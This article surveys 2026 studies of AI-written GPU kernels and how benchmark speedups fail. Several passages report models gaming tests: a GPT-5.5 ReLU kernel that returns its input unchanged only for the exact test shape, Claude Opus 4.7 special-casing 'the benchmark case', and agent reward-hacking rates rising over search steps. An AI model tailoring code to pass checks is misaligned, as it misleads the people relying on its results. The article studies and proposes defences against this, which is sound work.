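Some fake kernels give correct answers at realistic speeds and can be found only by reading the code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds, including a kernel that the program defines but never calls, a kernel whose result it discards, and an optimized branch that it never enters. In each case PyTorch does the actual computation, as it did in Gimlet's Mamba 2 example.

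An outsider's test can also be wrong, so a failed replication should be checked as carefully as a record speedup. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal counted ten measurement errors of their own across 19 experiments, and two of these hid real speedups. Their home-made timing loop paused between runs, which let the GPU's clock slow down and led them to retract a genuine result. In another case, they forgot to reset the random number generator before building the second network, so the two networks got different weights and three correct convolutions looked 140% wrong. They recommend first running the whole test on a hand-written kernel known to work, a step that exposed four of their ten errors.

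### A 104x kernel that returned garbage

In January 2026 Wafer, a startup that builds an AI agent for GPU programming, published a false record of its own. Its *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD's MI300X chip that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax. The kernel was measured at 0.020 milliseconds, a speedup of 104.89x.

The linear layer alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, or 1.7 quadrillion per second at the claimed speed. If additions count as well, that is about 20 times the chip's FP32 peak, which AMD lists as about 163 trillion operations per second. Wafer overstates the factor as roughly 1,000, but the claimed time is impossible either way. Just reading the layer's weights takes at least 0.2 milliseconds at the chip's memory speed, ten times the claimed runtime of the whole kernel.

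The kernel asked for 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block of threads, 256 more than the chip has. The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using didn't report an error, and the output was garbage. Wafer explains that two small arrays were reading and writing uninitialized memory. That accounts for wrong numbers but not for the short time, since the code still contains every multiplication loop. More likely the GPU never ran the kernel, and the harness read whatever was in the output buffer. (The printed kernel for Sakana AI's 381x record also asks for too much shared memory.)

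The garbage passed because the test allowed an error of 0.001, while softmax over 16,384 classes gives values of around 0.00006. An array of zeros would usually pass too. Wafer became suspicious of the speedup and re-tested the kernel with its existing defences, most of them adopted from the CUDA-L2 team's code, but the kernel passed again.

Those defences already ran each kernel several times on the same inputs, but only to compare timings. Wafer now also keeps the outputs and requires them to match bit for bit. The garbage output changed from run to run, so this determinism test rejects the kernel even on the old version of AMD's software. A newer version blocks the launch. The test takes little extra compute, but a kernel that returns the same wrong answer every time will pass it. A correct kernel can also fail if its threads add numbers in a varying order, because the rounding then changes.

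A better tolerance would address the problem more directly. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal found that an array of zeros passes 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks at the tolerance for 16-bit formats. They replace the fixed allowance with a requirement that the error be less than 2% of the size of the correct output. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and whether the result has required properties, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have rejected both of their broken softmax kernels.

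### From 1.43x to 0.88x

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Meta, is the largest published re-measurement of KernelBench. It tested seven models in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. The tests ran on an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, and measured speedups against PyTorch eager.

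Zhang and colleagues changed the standard test in two ways. They switched on TF32 for the baseline, and they required every kernel to be correct on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over the tasks it solved fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, and no model averaged above 1x at any of the three levels. GPT-5.5's kernels were still faster than PyTorch's on 53% of the tasks.

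Where matrix multiplication dominates, the change of baseline had a larger effect than the new inputs. On Level 2, the TF32 baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the new inputs then lowered it to 0.85x. On the single operations of Level 1, the new inputs reduced the mean from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90x.

The most extreme case was a ReLU kernel with a speedup of 374x. KernelBench's current inputs for this task are all positive, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5's code returned the input untouched if it had the exact shape used in the test, and ran a proper kernel for any other shape. A tester who tried new shapes would therefore have found nothing wrong, but reversing the signs of the test inputs exposed the trick. The hardware limit also shows that the speedup wasn't real. Reading and writing an array of this size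 takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on an H200, so for a real 374x speedup, PyTorch would have needed a full second to run ReLU.

The shape check makes this look much more deliberate than Sakana AI's triangular kernel, whose code contained an ordinary launch error. Zhang and colleagues call it deliberate reward hacking. The code shows that the shortcut was tailored to the test, but they don't report any model reasoning that would settle why the model wrote it.

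The 0.88x figure probably understates what the models could do. Zhang and colleagues replaced only the baseline's timing, so generated programs that called PyTorch's own matrix multiplication may still have run in plain FP32 against a TF32 baseline. They acknowledge that their correction penalizes programs that call cuBLAS. In one task, a program that fused four steps after a matrix multiplication ran at 0.21x PyTorch's speed in FP32, while the same design reached 1.70x in BF16. Running the matrix multiplication in the slower format could explain the FP32 result. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to fusion saving a smaller share of the time in FP32, but a small saving can't make a program nearly five times slower than PyTorch.

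The BF16 comparison is fairer because both sides use Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5's mean BF16 speedups were 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on whole networks. The gains came from fusion. Zhang and colleagues didn't use torch.compile as a baseline, and it would probably have matched some of those gains.

They also used two models to check for hacks in the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both changes. Six were flagged by both models, and four of those turned out to be real hacks. That number is reassuringly low, but both models had written some of the kernels they were checking, and a hack flagged by only one of them wasn't counted.

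### Fast only where the search measured

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested whether kernels stay fast on configurations not used in the search that produced them. He used 22 scientific computing and cryptography tasks, written for Apple's GPUs, and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, a model revised the current best kernel, and the program kept the revision if it scored higher on a few measured configurations. After the search, Gallego timed the winning kernel once on a new configuration, such as a different size or cryptographic parameter.

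The 65 completed runs produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 5% faster than the starting code on the measured configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) failed on the new configuration, either because the gain there was below 5% or because the answer was wrong. Gallego read the code of all sixteen:

- Nine had fast code for the measured configurations and slow code for everything else. A kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 was 8.14x faster when a certain parameter was 2, which the model had called "the benchmark case", and ran at 0.90x with a parameter of 3.
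- Two gave wrong answers outside the measured configurations. One of these had a speedup of 36.5x where the search could see it.
- Three used a method that suited the measured sizes or data but not the new ones.
- Two were real improvements that had no room to show, because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware limit at the new size.

So 14 of the 53 wins, or 26%, had a real fault. This count may still be too low, because Gallego had accidentally revealed the new configuration in the instructions for three tasks. In four runs, the winning kernel passed the test with a special branch for that configuration. When he repeated these tasks without the hint, the branches disappeared, and one kernel's speedup on the new configuration fell from 2.31x to 0.68x.

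Specializing a kernel is sometimes reasonable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed in their tests because they consider tuning for a known shape a legitimate CUDA optimization, and a company that runs one model at one size would agree. Gallego, however, explicitly asked for code that works with any parameters. He also used a simple starting kernel as his baseline rather than a tuned library, so his study is better evidence of how well speedups transfer than of how large they are.

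### Faster kernels, same training speed

A kernel can be correct and fast in isolation and still not help the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured how often this happens. *SpecBench* (2026) includes the full study as an appendix. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 optimized kernels for 43 tasks over 100 steps, and saw only the kernel's own speedup. The researchers then put each kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the training speed.

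In 73.8% of the kernel experiments, the kernel ran faster by itself, but training either got no faster or failed. The study labels all of these cases reward hacking. Across its experiments, the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to check their work for cheating lowered the rate in kernel experiments from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings but did not lower it in two others.

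The label is too broad, because ordinary timing noise can easily hide a real speedup of an operation that takes up only 1% of training time, and a kernel with only a forward pass may break a training program without any cheating. The 73.8% is better read as the share of kernel speedups that made no measurable difference to training, which is still a bad result for anyone planning to save money with them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) later applied the same design to agents that rewrite their own software, using 38 pairs of kernels and training programs. It found that later versions of the agent hacked less often.

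Agarwal, Garg and Singhal show why the difference is so often small. They profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs and added up the time spent in operations where a new kernel had a realistic chance of helping. In a 70-billion-parameter language model, those operations took only 8.9% of the running time, because 85.9% went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned. They project an overall gain of 1.32% from AI-written kernels. This projection is generous because it uses the success rate and speedups they measured on recommendation systems. With the figures from their KernelBench test, the gain would be about 0.7%.

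### Gains that held up

That KernelBench test is also good evidence that some speedups are real. GPT-5.6 wrote kernels for 56 single operations, and Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the fastest of three baselines, in BF16. After re-timing and all their checks, 22 kernels were still faster, with a median speedup of 1.235x and a maximum of 3.057x. Three of the 22 were convolutions. These speedups are modest, but they passed most of the tests that had invalidated the records of 2025.

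Recommendation systems had more room for improvement, and the model beat the baselines on 5 of 12 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.552x. The best kernel looked up entries in eight tables at once and wrote them directly into the combined output. It was 6.917x faster than the best baseline, and its output matched PyTorch's exactly. The operations where new kernels could help took up 58.2% of a recommendation system's running time, and the projected overall gain was 8.63%.

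At the MLSys 2026 conference, outsiders judged a contest for kernels that run language models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 245 submissions. The SyFI team, from the University of Washington, used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and no human wrote or edited any kernel code. The agents wrote a working version in Triton, a simpler language for GPU programming, translated it to CUDA and then improved it with a profiler.

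The team's fully automatic entries won first place for one type of attention kernel and third place for another. An entry in which people gave the agent brief directions came second in its category. Kamahori and colleagues published all five kernels, so others can re-run them. The placings show that agents could compete with strong teams on kernels that matter in practice, but neither the placings nor the team's post shows how much faster the kernels were than the ones companies already used.

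Comparisons with production software have had mixed results. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 30 operations and 440 input shapes taken from records of a working computer cluster. The agents' kernels reached at most about 10% of the hardware limit, mostly because the agents lacked specialist knowledge. The same researchers then built an agent with a library of expert advice and example kernels, and in a case study its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned production code. Kamahori and colleagues built VibeServe, a system that generates all the software that serves a language model. They report that the generated software only matched the leading open-source packages on a common, heavily optimized setup, but was 1.69x to 6.27x faster on unusual ones.

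The largest well-controlled figure is from *ForgeKernel* (November 2026), which reports a geometric mean speedup of 5.54x on 26 kernels for running language models, measured on a Blackwell B200 chip. The figures come from the public leaderboard of SOL-ExecBench, whose harness has defences against hidden streams and stored results, and the mean includes any kernels that were slower than the baseline. But the speedup is measured against the benchmark's official scoring baseline, so it doesn't show how much faster the kernels are than the best production kernels. On a second benchmark, for Huawei's AI chips, hidden test cases make up 80% of the combined score. *ForgeKernel* notes that its speedups there don't mean that every hidden case passed.
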